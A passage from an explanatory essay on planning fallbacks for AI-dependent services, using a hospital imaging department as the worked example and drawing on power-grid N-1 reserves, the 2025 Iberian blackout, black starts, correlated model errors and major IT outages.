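Conventional software must already be running alongside the AI to be useful as soon as the AI fails. The firm in Shelby's example that scrapped its payment-screening rules could instead have kept applying them to every payment and recording the results, while acting only on the model's. If the model failed, the rules would already have current customer lists and a recent record of false alarms, which rules left unused for two years would lack. The imaging department's worklist is simpler. It keeps urgent scans at the top when the AI stops, though it doesn't read them.

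People count as spinning reserve only if they have time to spare. A radiologist whose day is already full provides none, like a generator at full output. If the AI fails, the ten radiologists can still read 500 scans, and the reserve is whatever the department can add to that.

The department should also publish in advance the order in which it will postpone scans. It might delay routine follow-ups of stable conditions first, then other routine scans, and never an urgent one. The order must not depend on the AI's ranking of the scans, which would be unavailable if the AI failed. It also needs a limit on how long a scan can wait, so that a follow-up postponed on Monday isn't postponed again every day that week.

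### How quickly people take over

Most experiments on taking over from automation concern driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading.

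Drivers who take back control may not drive well right away. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues measured drivers' steering and eye movements after the automation switched off. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, several times longer than the typical driver in the first experiment took to resume control.

These seconds don't apply directly to a hospital or a bank, where taking over may mean opening different software and working through a case from the beginning. But staff there probably also need time after taking over before they perform normally, and a plan should allow for it. Suppose scans arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, so the department receives about 38 urgent ones an hour. Without AI, the ten radiologists can normally read about 62 scans an hour. If they worked at half that pace in the first hour, they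 would read 31, and about seven urgent scans would wait until the second hour.

People are much worse at taking over when nobody has told them the automation is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

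The radiologists who check the AI's reports are therefore not a dependable reserve during a silent failure, even though they are qualified and at their desks. They become dependable once the hospital has detected the failure and hidden the AI's suggestions. A warning that leaves the suggestions on the screen might not be enough. Staff who have worked with AI for years may also have lost some of their speed and accuracy without it, which would make the figure of 50 scans a day too high.

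### The radio beacons behind satellite navigation

The US government sized its fallback for aircraft navigation by deciding what service to preserve. Aircraft in the United States navigate mainly by Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. Before that, they relied on a network of ground radio beacons called VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional range). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is closing some of the beacons and keeping the rest in case GPS signals fail or someone jams them.

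FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) sets a target for coverage across the contiguous United States. An aircraft at least 5,000 feet above the ground should have nearly continuous beacon coverage and be within 100 nautical miles (about 185 kilometres) of an airport where it can land using ground-based radio equipment, without GPS or radar. According to FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, this is meant to let pilots continue through the affected area from beacon to beacon or divert to one of those airports.

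This is much less than GPS provides. Beacon coverage below 5,000 feet may have gaps, and aircraft without GPS fly less efficiently. But the lower standard let the FAA plan to close 302 beacons and keep 594, about two thirds of the total. The FAA is also extending beacons' official range at 5,000 feet from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area one beacon can serve. Aircraft need no new equipment to use the longer range. By July 2025, the FAA had closed 200 beacons and published 430 of the 502 planned range changes.

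The planned fallback has grown. The FAA now intends to keep over 100 more beacons than the original goal of about 480, according to *VOR Minimum Operational Network* from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The
 paper also notes that several rural areas in the West miss the 100-mile target because the old network didn't cover them well enough either.

Ground beacons are useful only to aircraft that can receive their signals. The FAA does not require private aircraft with the more accurate type of GPS receiver to carry any other means of navigation. It tells pilots to keep practising beacon approaches and warns them not to load the approach into their GPS when they do. Airliners mainly use a different backup, which calculates their position from their distances to several ground stations. The FAA is adding stations so that losing any one won't leave a gap at high altitude, which amounts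 to applying N-1 to the fallback. By July 2025, 17 of the 126 new stations were working.

### The imaging service without its AI

The hospital can set a minimum in the same way, by first promising to read every urgent scan on the day it arrives. There are 300 urgent scans a day, and a radiologist can read 50 a day without AI, so six radiologists are enough. The department has ten, so it could lose the AI on a day when four were absent and still keep that promise with no reserve, provided it postponed every routine scan.

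Reading the routine scans as well takes far more staff. If all ten radiologists work about an hour and a half longer, they can each read 10 more scans, which adds 100. Four on-call radiologists add 4 × 50 = 200. The number of scans that must wait each day is

$$1{,}000 - (500 + 100 + 200) = 200.$$

The department reads all 300 urgent scans and 500 of the 700 routine ones, so 200 routine scans wait. If one radiologist is already away, it loses 50 readings in regular hours and 10 in overtime, and 260 routine scans wait. If instead the on-call radiologists need two hours to arrive on the first morning, they read only 150 scans that day, and 250 routine scans wait.

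Even a partial reserve greatly shortens waits in a long outage. With overtime and on-call staff, the department could read 500 routine scans a day, and 3,800 would be waiting after 19 days. Without them, it could read only 200 a day, and 9,500 would be waiting. If the AI stayed out and the department read the oldest scans first, a new routine scan would then wait about eight days with the reserve and about 47 days without it.

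Those figures assume that people can work overtime for 19 days in a row, which is doubtful. If overtime stopped after a week, 5,000 scans would be waiting by the end and the delay would be about twelve days.

Under NERC's rule, the department would need a reserve of 500 readings, equal to its most severe single contingency, and it has 300. Postponing the other 200 could count toward the reserve only if it were agreed in advance, like the factories' agreements to use less power. The referring doctors might, for example, agree which scans can safely wait a week. Without such an agreement, postponing the scans is load shedding, and the department has less than full N-1 cover.

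To avoid postponing any scans, the hospital would need eight on-call radiologists as well as the overtime (100 + 8 × 50 = 500), or ten without overtime. It could put all ten extra radiologists on the ordinary daily rota so that nobody had to be called in, but it would then employ 20 people to read 1,000 scans, as many as it would need without AI. The AI might still make their work easier or more accurate, but it would no longer save any staff.

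The comparison with the grid has a serious weakness, because the imaging department needs a much larger reserve relative to its workload. On the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain and Portugal were using about 36,000 MW, so reserve for a 2,000 MW loss was less than 6% of demand. The imaging department would need a reserve equal to half its daily work. If the AI made each radiologist four times as fast instead of twice as fast, the share would rise to three quarters. N-1 is practical for a large grid because no single generator supplies much of its power, whereas one AI system may support everybody in a department.

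The hospital could reduce the largest loss by using two AI systems from different suppliers, each supporting five radiologists. If one failed, five radiologists would still read 100 scans each and the other five would read 50 each, for a total of 750. The four on-call radiologists would add 200, and the five without AI would read the last 50 in overtime. The hospital would have full N-1 cover with the staff it already has, as long as the two systems didn't fail together.

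The hospital would still have to rebuild its reserve after a failure, as a grid operator does. This is a smaller task with a single AI system, because an AI that has already failed can't be lost again. The next most severe contingency is the absence of one radiologist, who reads 60 scans a day with overtime. One more person on call would nearly cover that. The grid's 90-minute deadline would be unrealistic for a hospital, but the hospital might be able to find that person before the next morning.

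### When every hospital loses the same AI

Keeping even four radiologists on call may be too much for one hospital, so five similar hospitals might share four instead of keeping 20 in total. If only one hospital loses its AI, perhaps because its own connection breaks, it can call on all four and manage as before, with 200 routine scans waiting each day.

If all five hospitals use the same AI and the supplier goes down, each gets 0.8 of a radiologist from the shared reserve, or 40 extra scans a day. With overtime, each can read 500 + 100 + 40 = 640 scans a day, leaving 360 routine ones to wait. The hospitals can still read all the urgent scans, but the reserve loses most of its value in the outage that affects the most patients.

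If the five hospitals followed NERC's rule as a group, they would find this problem while planning. The supplier is a single point of failure for all of them, so their most severe single contingency is the loss of 5 × 500 = 2,500 readings a day. The group would need as much reserve as the hospitals would need separately. Sharing would work better among hospitals that used different AI systems, if those systems were independent. Even then, they could adopt the European limit of 30%, so that each hospital would count on its partners for no more than 150 of its 500 readings, or three radiologists, and have a plan for days when those three were busy elsewhere.

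## Making sure the backup does not fail with the AI

With two AI systems from different suppliers, the imaging department could lose either one and still read all 1,000 scans a day. But if one event stopped both, the department could read only 500, plus whatever overtime and on-call staff added. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components, sometimes including the backups, fail from one shared cause. The N-1 criterion protects a service well only if such failures are rare, or if planners have found the shared cause and added it to their list of contingencies.

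### How Spain and Portugal lost power

On April 28, 2025, the Iberian grid had plenty of spare power, but many of its power plants shared a weakness in how they handled voltage. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and its equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. That morning, many Spanish plants were absorbing it, which held the voltage down.

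Shortly after noon, power and voltage swung twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines, but these steps raised the voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. From 12:32 p.m., the output of large wind and solar plants fell by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less just when more absorption was needed to hold the voltage down.

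At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage at other plants. Protective relays then disconnected those plants too, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the rest. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces a second later. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first disconnection, the peninsula had lost its last link to France and the grid had collapsed.

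Automatic load shedding, which is meant for power shortages, worked as designed but may have done harm here. Disconnecting customers reduces the power that lines carry, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) therefore warns that load shedding tends to worsen high voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who gets the blame, paid for the review, but the warning applies to grids in general. Operators had coils called shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but they had to connect them by hand. About 42% of the reactor capacity was still off at 12:32, and nobody could connect it in time.

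Regional planners had found no breach of N-1 before the blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, concludes that events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It blames plants that disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and others that absorbed too little reactive power. The Spanish government found that the operator's system did not have enough voltage control. Deputy Prime Minister Sara Aagesen said that earlier action could have prevented the collapse, as Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reported. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by 49 investigators, found no single root cause. The causes it lists include failings by plant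 owners, the slow manual reactors, and Spanish rules that left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect.

Red Eléctrica's statement is true of the total number of plants lost, but N-1 concerns the next single loss. The Granada transformer was one component carrying 355 MW, far less than the reserve could cover. If its loss set off the others, the grid already couldn't withstand a single loss, although the studies had found it secure. Albustami and Taha note that standard N-1 checks don't cover the voltage at each plant's relay, which can differ from the voltage on the main network.

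The shared control setting seems to have mattered a lot. Albustami and Taha simulated a dangerous event in each of three test grids, and the events disconnected 11, 4 and 17 further plants. When they let the plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, the same events disconnected 2, 0 and 1 further plants.

The failure of one AI supplier could conceivably cause another to fail in a similar way. If a large supplier failed and its customers all switched to a competitor within minutes, the extra load might slow the competitor down or make it fail too. A hospital that plans to switch suppliers during an outage should find out whether the second supplier guarantees it capacity when many other customers are switching at the same time.

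### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, $\beta$, that take out all the redundant components at once. If each of two suppliers is unavailable for a share $q$ of the time, both are down for a share of roughly

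$$Q = \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2 + \beta q.$$

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and $\beta q$ covers the shared ones.

A supplier that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such suppliers failed independently, both would be down for only 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 0.9 hours. If 10% of failures are shared, the figure is

$$(0.009^2 + 0.001) \times 8{,}760 \approx 9.5 \text{ hours}.$$

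The second supplier still removes almost 90% of the downtime. But shared failures account for 8.8 of the remaining 9.5 hours, and more suppliers won't reduce those, so adding a third would save only about 40 minutes a year. Halving the shared fraction to 5%, perhaps by choosing a supplier that uses a different cloud company, would save more than four hours.

The 10% is an assumption, and an organisation would need a long record to check it. If one outage in ten were shared, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing no shared outage in 14, the number Ripper recorded in a month of monitoring three suppliers. That chance falls below 5% only at 29 outages. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the task is hopeless for extremely reliable systems, and that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately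 written programs fail independently. A planner is better off assuming that some failures are shared and looking for the causes.

Annual averages also don't show how long each failure lasts. A single 19-day withdrawal affecting both suppliers would cause 456 hours of downtime, as much as 48 years of joint downtime at the average rate. The hospital could have excellent figures for decades and then lose both suppliers at once, a contingency that having a second supplier doesn't cover.

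### Programs that failed on the same cases

The calculation so far concerns outages, but a backup also has to give the right answers. Some software engineers hoped to ensure this by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer, so that two correct versions would override a faulty one. The method works well if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat that required launching an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those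 of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of those possibilities. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so keeping the teams apart did not prevent shared faults.

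The same data also give a good reason to have a second version. On average, a program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. That is roughly 36 times as often as independence would predict, but less than one-fiftieth as often as a single program failed. Knight and Leveson concluded only that users of the method should expect less from it than the assumption of independence would predict, not that it never works.

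Knight and Leveson describe two systems that could respond to a disagreement between two versions of a program without having to pick the correct one. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to fly on and land. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if their results differed. Both systems used the second program to detect a problem and relied on something simpler as the fallback.

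Writing several versions of the same program used to be expensive enough to discourage people. Language models have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes every version, its misunderstandings may well cause the same faults in all of them.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

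Using a backup model from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that replaces a good model with another good one may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

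*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a vote can't select it when most of the models make the same mistake.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

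Shared training data is a likely reason that model families resemble each other. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research that traces the resemblance to overlapping training text, similar methods of adjusting models after initial training, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

Models share errors partly because some questions have wrong answers that almost any model is likely to give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this when comparing 38 models on ten sets of questions. It scored each pair of models on a scale where 0 meant no more shared errors than expected and 1 meant the maximum possible. It also measured how similar each pair's writing was by testing how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. The pairs with the most similar writing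 scored 0.167 for shared errors, and those with the least similar scored 0.086.

So a hospital might roughly halve the excess by choosing a dissimilar backup. The link is fairly weak, though, and a dissimilar backup would still miss a tumour on a scan that fools any model. Engineers also have no settled way of building AI systems to fail differently. Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko, in *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, leave two-version designs to future research and say that techniques for making AI systems diverse still need to be developed.

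All these measurements concern language models, mostly on exam-style questions, and systems that mark scans could be more alike or less alike. The hospital can find out by running both of its AI systems on the old scans with known diagnoses that it already uses to detect silent failures. Each system marks a scan as either suspicious or not, so when both are wrong they give the same answer, and comparing them does not reveal the mistake. Suppose each system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about two or three scans, and the hospital would catch nearly all of the first system's mistakes by comparing the two. If both were wrong on 20 of the same scans, it would catch 30 of those mistakes and miss 20.

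A comparison like this would still help the hospital spot possible errors. In the second case the systems would disagree on 60 scans, which one radiologist could reread in little more than a day. But the hospital couldn't treat agreement as proof that the AI was right, so it would still need the tests on known cases.

### Shared clouds, chips and updates

Two AI suppliers can also fail together because they depend on the same company. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their users, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at once. A customer who had paid for one as a backup to the other might have been unable to reach either. Rival AI companies also rent computers from some of the same cloud companies, and many depend on Nvidia chips. A serious flaw in the chips, or in the software that controls them, could force several suppliers to take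 machines out of service at the same time.

The hospital could also lose both of its AI systems in one afternoon if it reached them through websites with a security flaw like the one that prompted the NSA's warning in November. A government order could have the same effect. The US government's interventions in 2026 affected both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a second American supplier gives limited protection against a change in US policy. A foreign supplier or a model that the hospital runs on its own computers might give more protection, but it could still make the same errors.

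Conventional software can fail in the same way. On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly and receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, and some organisations needed days to recover.

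These organisations failed together because they had all installed the same program, which received the same update at about the same time. They didn't have to share a building, an electricity supplier or a line of business. Spare computers didn't help if they were also on and running the program. In the imaging department, such an update could leave both AI systems working while the radiologists had no screens to read scans on. The hospital could guard against this by updating its viewing stations in two groups, a few hours apart. The later group would stay exposed to attackers for those hours, and attackers now exploit new flaws quickly, so the delay has to be short.

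### A second AI or a non-AI fallback

The main reason to have a second AI supplier is that short outages are common. Once the hospital has connected and tested the second system, all ten radiologists can switch to it when the first goes down and keep reading 100 scans each. Patients would hardly notice most outages, and the hospital wouldn't need the eight on-call radiologists and the overtime required to cover the same loss with people.

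The reason for a non-AI fallback is that a second AI can't cover every failure. The failures it can't cover are probably much rarer than those it can, but they include the longest withdrawals and the errors that are hardest to detect. A second AI can't help if an order or a security flaw takes AI systems in general offline, and switching to the second AI can't correct a mistake that both systems make.

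| Contingency | Does a second AI supplier cover it? | Do radiologists without AI cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier has an outage or withdraws a model | Yes | Yes, at lower volume |
| One supplier's model fails silently | Yes, once the hospital detects it | Yes, once the hospital detects it and hides the AI's marks |
| Both models make the same error | No | Largely, on the same conditions |
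| A cloud or network company used by both suppliers fails | No | Yes, if the scans don't depend on that company |
| An order or a security flaw takes AI systems offline generally | No | Yes, for as long as staff can keep it up |
| An update crashes the hospital's own computers | No | Only with unaffected viewing stations |

Radiologists can also make the same errors as an AI. Both may miss a faint tumour, especially if the AI learned from radiologists' diagnoses. But people don't all stop working because of one software update or one letter from a government department, so they are a better backup for the lower rows of the table.

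The imaging department can use a second AI to keep up its normal volume through ordinary outages, and rely on people to keep its promise to read all 300 urgent scans on the day they arrive. With ten radiologists, the promise costs nothing extra. But the second AI could make the department look so secure that the hospital cuts staff. Five radiologists could read only 250 scans a day without AI, which wouldn't cover even the urgent ones. The department would still pass an N-1 test that listed only the loss of one supplier.

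### AI inside the fallback

A fallback may also depend on AI without anyone planning it. Radiologists often dictate their reports, and dictation software uses AI to recognise speech. If that software relied on the same supplier as the imaging AI, an outage at the supplier would also force radiologists to type their reports. Suppose typing cut the number of scans each radiologist could read without the imaging AI from 50 a day to 40. The department could then read 400 scans a day instead of 500. That would still cover the urgent scans, but the department could read only 100 routine scans instead of 200.

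Outside companies can introduce the same dependence. The hospital might hire a reading service to provide its four on-call radiologists. If the service uses the same imaging AI, it might be able to read 400 scans a day normally but only 200 when the AI fails. It might also have other customers who need help on the same day. The contract should state how many scans the service can read without AI and how many other hospitals can call on the same radiologists.

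Shelby's list of AI components should therefore cover the fallback as well as the normal service. Staff could trace the path a scan would take from the scanner to the signed report with the AI switched off, and write down every program and outside company it would need. The list should also include logins, phone systems and staff rotas, because a radiologist who can't sign in or be reached adds nothing to the reserve.

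A fallback that runs without AI can still contain errors from an AI used to prepare it. For example, a bank's fixed payment-screening rules might include a list of suspicious accounts that an AI compiled last month. The rules will keep working when the AI goes down, but if the AI wrongly left an account off the list, they will let that account's payments through. This will happen even if the bank switched to the rules because it no longer trusted the AI. The bank can keep the list as long as people check a sample of it against other records before the bank has to rely on it.

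## Restarting after everything has stopped

A fallback keeps part of a service going while people repair the rest. When the whole service has stopped, staff must restart it from nothing, as grid operators do in a black start. A hospital would face this if a cyber attack or a faulty update took down its imaging AI together with the computers, logins and phones that people need to work without it. If it lost only the AI, its radiologists would still be reading scans.

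### How a dead grid restarts

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. A black-start plant has its own source, such as a battery or a diesel generator. Hydroelectric plants suit the job because they need little power to open the gates that let water into their turbines.

FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) describes the next steps. Operators isolate a route, called a cranking path, between the black-start plant and a larger plant. They energise the route with power from the black-start plant and use that power to start the larger one. Then they connect customers in small blocks, because generators need some demand to run steadily. The result is an island, a small grid cut off from everything else. Operators usually build several islands at once, enlarge them and join them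 together.

Islands are fragile because they have so little inertia. If operators connect a block of customers who use power $\Delta P$, the frequency at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the total capacity of the generators, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning rotors could supply that capacity. Suppose an island has 100 MW of generators, a normal frequency of 50 cycles per second (hertz) and an $H$ of 4 seconds. Connecting a district that uses 10 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.625 hertz every second. Without any response from the governors, it would drop by a full hertz in 1.6 seconds. On a grid 300 times as large, the same drop would take eight minutes. The district may also draw more than its usual 10 MW, because refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different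 times all switch on together.

One generator in each island holds the frequency constant by adjusting its output to every change in demand, while the others share the load. Not every plant can hold the frequency constant, and one Texas transmission company told the study team that nobody had a verified list of those that could. The company also said it had had trouble with plants unfamiliar with the task.

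Before joining two islands, operators match their frequency and voltage and wait until their alternating currents rise and fall together. If they close the switch at the wrong moment, a surge can disconnect the generators, and they have to start again.

### Why order matters

A restart plan sometimes has to restore power to a gas compressor before a hospital. The hospital can wait only if its generator works, while the compressor may supply fuel to the next power station, which will then supply thousands of other customers. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) therefore advises planners to separate customers who badly need power from equipment that the restart itself needs. Endesa's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, a Spanish utility's account of restoration, includes checking hospitals' generators among the tasks before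 reconnection.

Priority lists can become too long to be useful. After the Texas winter storm of February 2021, one transmission company's list grew from about 200 sites to more than 2,000, because facilities could nominate themselves. Another company wanted to know which sites should come first right after a blackout, and which should come first two hours, a day and two days later.

To find a workable restart order, planners can list every component and draw an arrow from it to each thing it needs in order to start. If the arrows form no loops, planners can first start the components that need nothing, then the ones that depend on them. If there is a loop, no order will work until somebody gives one of its components another way to start. Loops are the main danger in a restart, and they're easy to overlook because everything in them is already running on an ordinary day.

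Texas had such a loop, because most of its black-start plants burned natural gas, and companies generally can't produce, process or move gas without electricity. The grid operator found in simulations that it had enough black-start plants, but it assumed that gas would keep flowing in a blackout. Some plants stored oil as a second fuel, but one owner reported needing outside electricity to start on oil. Companies' online systems for ordering gas might also be down, and many power and gas companies didn't know whom to call in an emergency.

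The Texas operator decided to require 72 hours of stored fuel starting with its next round of contracts, with exemptions if too few plants could comply. This breaks the loop for three days, but a longer restart could still run short of fuel because several owners said their plants burn oil faster than trucks can replace it. A restart may also depend on some plants getting permission to exceed pollution limits, and NERC advises checking that the process for requesting it would work during a blackout.

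### How close Texas came

Shortly before 2 a.m. on February 15, 2021, as power stations failed in the cold, the frequency of the Texas grid fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for about four and a half minutes. The rules allowed protective relays to disconnect generators after nine minutes at that level. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) estimates that after another four and a half minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 MW of generation and risked a complete blackout.

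At about 1:45 a.m., six of the state's 28 black-start units were wholly or partly unavailable. Four, with a combined capacity of 169 MW, had broken down or failed to start, and the other two had lost 73 MW between them, for a total loss of 14% of black-start capacity. Over the whole event, from February 8 to 20, 82% of the units, with 1,418 MW of the 1,711 MW total, failed, lost output or didn't start at some point. They may not all have been out at once, but during a restart lasting several days, operators could not have counted on the units that were working when it began.

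Fuel problems affected 39% of the units and freezing affected 18%, and some units had both. Mechanical and electrical faults caused the largest loss of capacity, at 1,799 MW, followed by fuel problems at 1,478 MW and freezing at 325 MW. These losses add up to more than the units' total capacity because some units failed more than once and each failure is counted.

The dependence on gas also made the emergency worse. Gas production in Texas fell to 70% below its January average. According to FERC and NERC, power outages caused 21.5% of the decline in production across the affected region. Some of these outages happened because ice and wind brought down power lines. Others happened because operators shed load to save the grid, and most of the gas facilities surveyed had no protection from this. The load shedding therefore reduced the supply of fuel to power stations.

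During another winter storm further east in December 2022, more than 150 black-start units, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, also had outages. Of these, 119 ran on gas. Severe cold therefore raises both the chance that a grid will need a black start and the chance that the attempt will fail.

### Restoring Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal had to carry out a real restart on April 28, 2025, after high voltage disconnected one power plant after another and the grid collapsed completely by 12:33 p.m. Spain could draw on neighbours that still had power. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary timeline (2025), operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44 p.m. and the link from Morocco at 1:04 p.m., while Spanish hydroelectric plants began their own black starts. Portugal, by contrast, started from its own plants and got outside help later, as Gouverneur (2025) notes in *Blackout in Spain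 and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. Its only land neighbour, Spain, had also lost power.

Both of Portugal's black-start plants failed on their first attempts, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. The first line from Spain came back at 18:36, which sped up the restart.

By 15:30 Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest, but some lines kept tripping. Power Magazine reports that operators failed to build a grid from local plants in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Solar and wind plants that operators couldn't control made the islands hard to balance. In a 100 MW island, a few megawatts of rooftop solar reconnecting automatically can undo an hour of restoration work.

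Communications also failed. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those at some distribution companies and power plants didn't. Many people in Portugal had no phone service for hours. In INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, the president of the telecoms regulator acknowledges that phone companies' backup systems weren't prepared. The European investigators recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks.

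Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00. Some customers still had no power then. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that 99.95% of Spanish demand was back at 07:00, three hours after the last substation had power.

The restart succeeded despite the failed attempts, largely because France and Morocco could help. Texas has much weaker links to its neighbours, about 1,220 MW in all, and FERC and NERC concluded that it couldn't rely on imports to restart. Spain's competition regulator found that some of the country's restart plans were out of date, according to Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026). González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator also wants closer control of the plants that would restart the grid.

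### When the repair tools are down too

Facebook ran into a circular dependence on October 4, 2021. Janardhan (2021), then the company's head of infrastructure, explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* that an engineer's command during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

The company's domain name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, then made the problem worse. Each was set to withdraw from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, since that usually meant a fault in its own connection. This time they all withdrew at once, and nobody could find Facebook's services. The protection was sensible but failed when every location used it together, much as the Iberian power plants had each disconnected to protect themselves.

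Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was also down. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing outages relied on the same name servers. So Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was designed to be hard to alter even with physical access.

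After the network was working again, the engineers still couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring it suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the software again. They brought services back gradually, using experience from drills in which they had taken whole regions offline, though they had never rehearsed losing the entire network. The outage lasted about six hours.

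A hospital can look for the same problem by listing what its technicians would need on the first morning and checking which items would work with the network, the login system and the AI all switched off. Passwords may be in a program that requires a login. Repair instructions may be on the hospital's internal website, and the staff phone list in its email system. Internet phones fail with the network, and so may electronic door locks. If technicians normally ask an AI assistant to find instructions or interpret error messages, they need another way to do so. A supplier's emergency support line is little use if callers must first sign in to get a ticket number.

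The AI should come back in stages, after the systems it depends on. The model may have changed during the outage, so the hospital could first test it on the 400 old scans with known diagnoses, using the same limit of 30 errors as before. Two radiologists could then use it for a few hours before the others join them. Grid operators similarly match two islands before closing the switch between them. The staged return disrupts the department little, because the other eight radiologists are already working without the AI.

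### Four months of recovery in Ireland

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), had to work without its computers for far longer. On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted many of its systems with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The HSE shut down the rest to stop the attack from spreading. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and hospitals across the country went back to pen and paper.

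PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE commissioned, found no detailed plan for recovering from a loss on that scale. Managers had to work out which systems to restore first during the emergency. The HSE also made offline copies of its backups only periodically, so it might have lost a great deal of data permanently.

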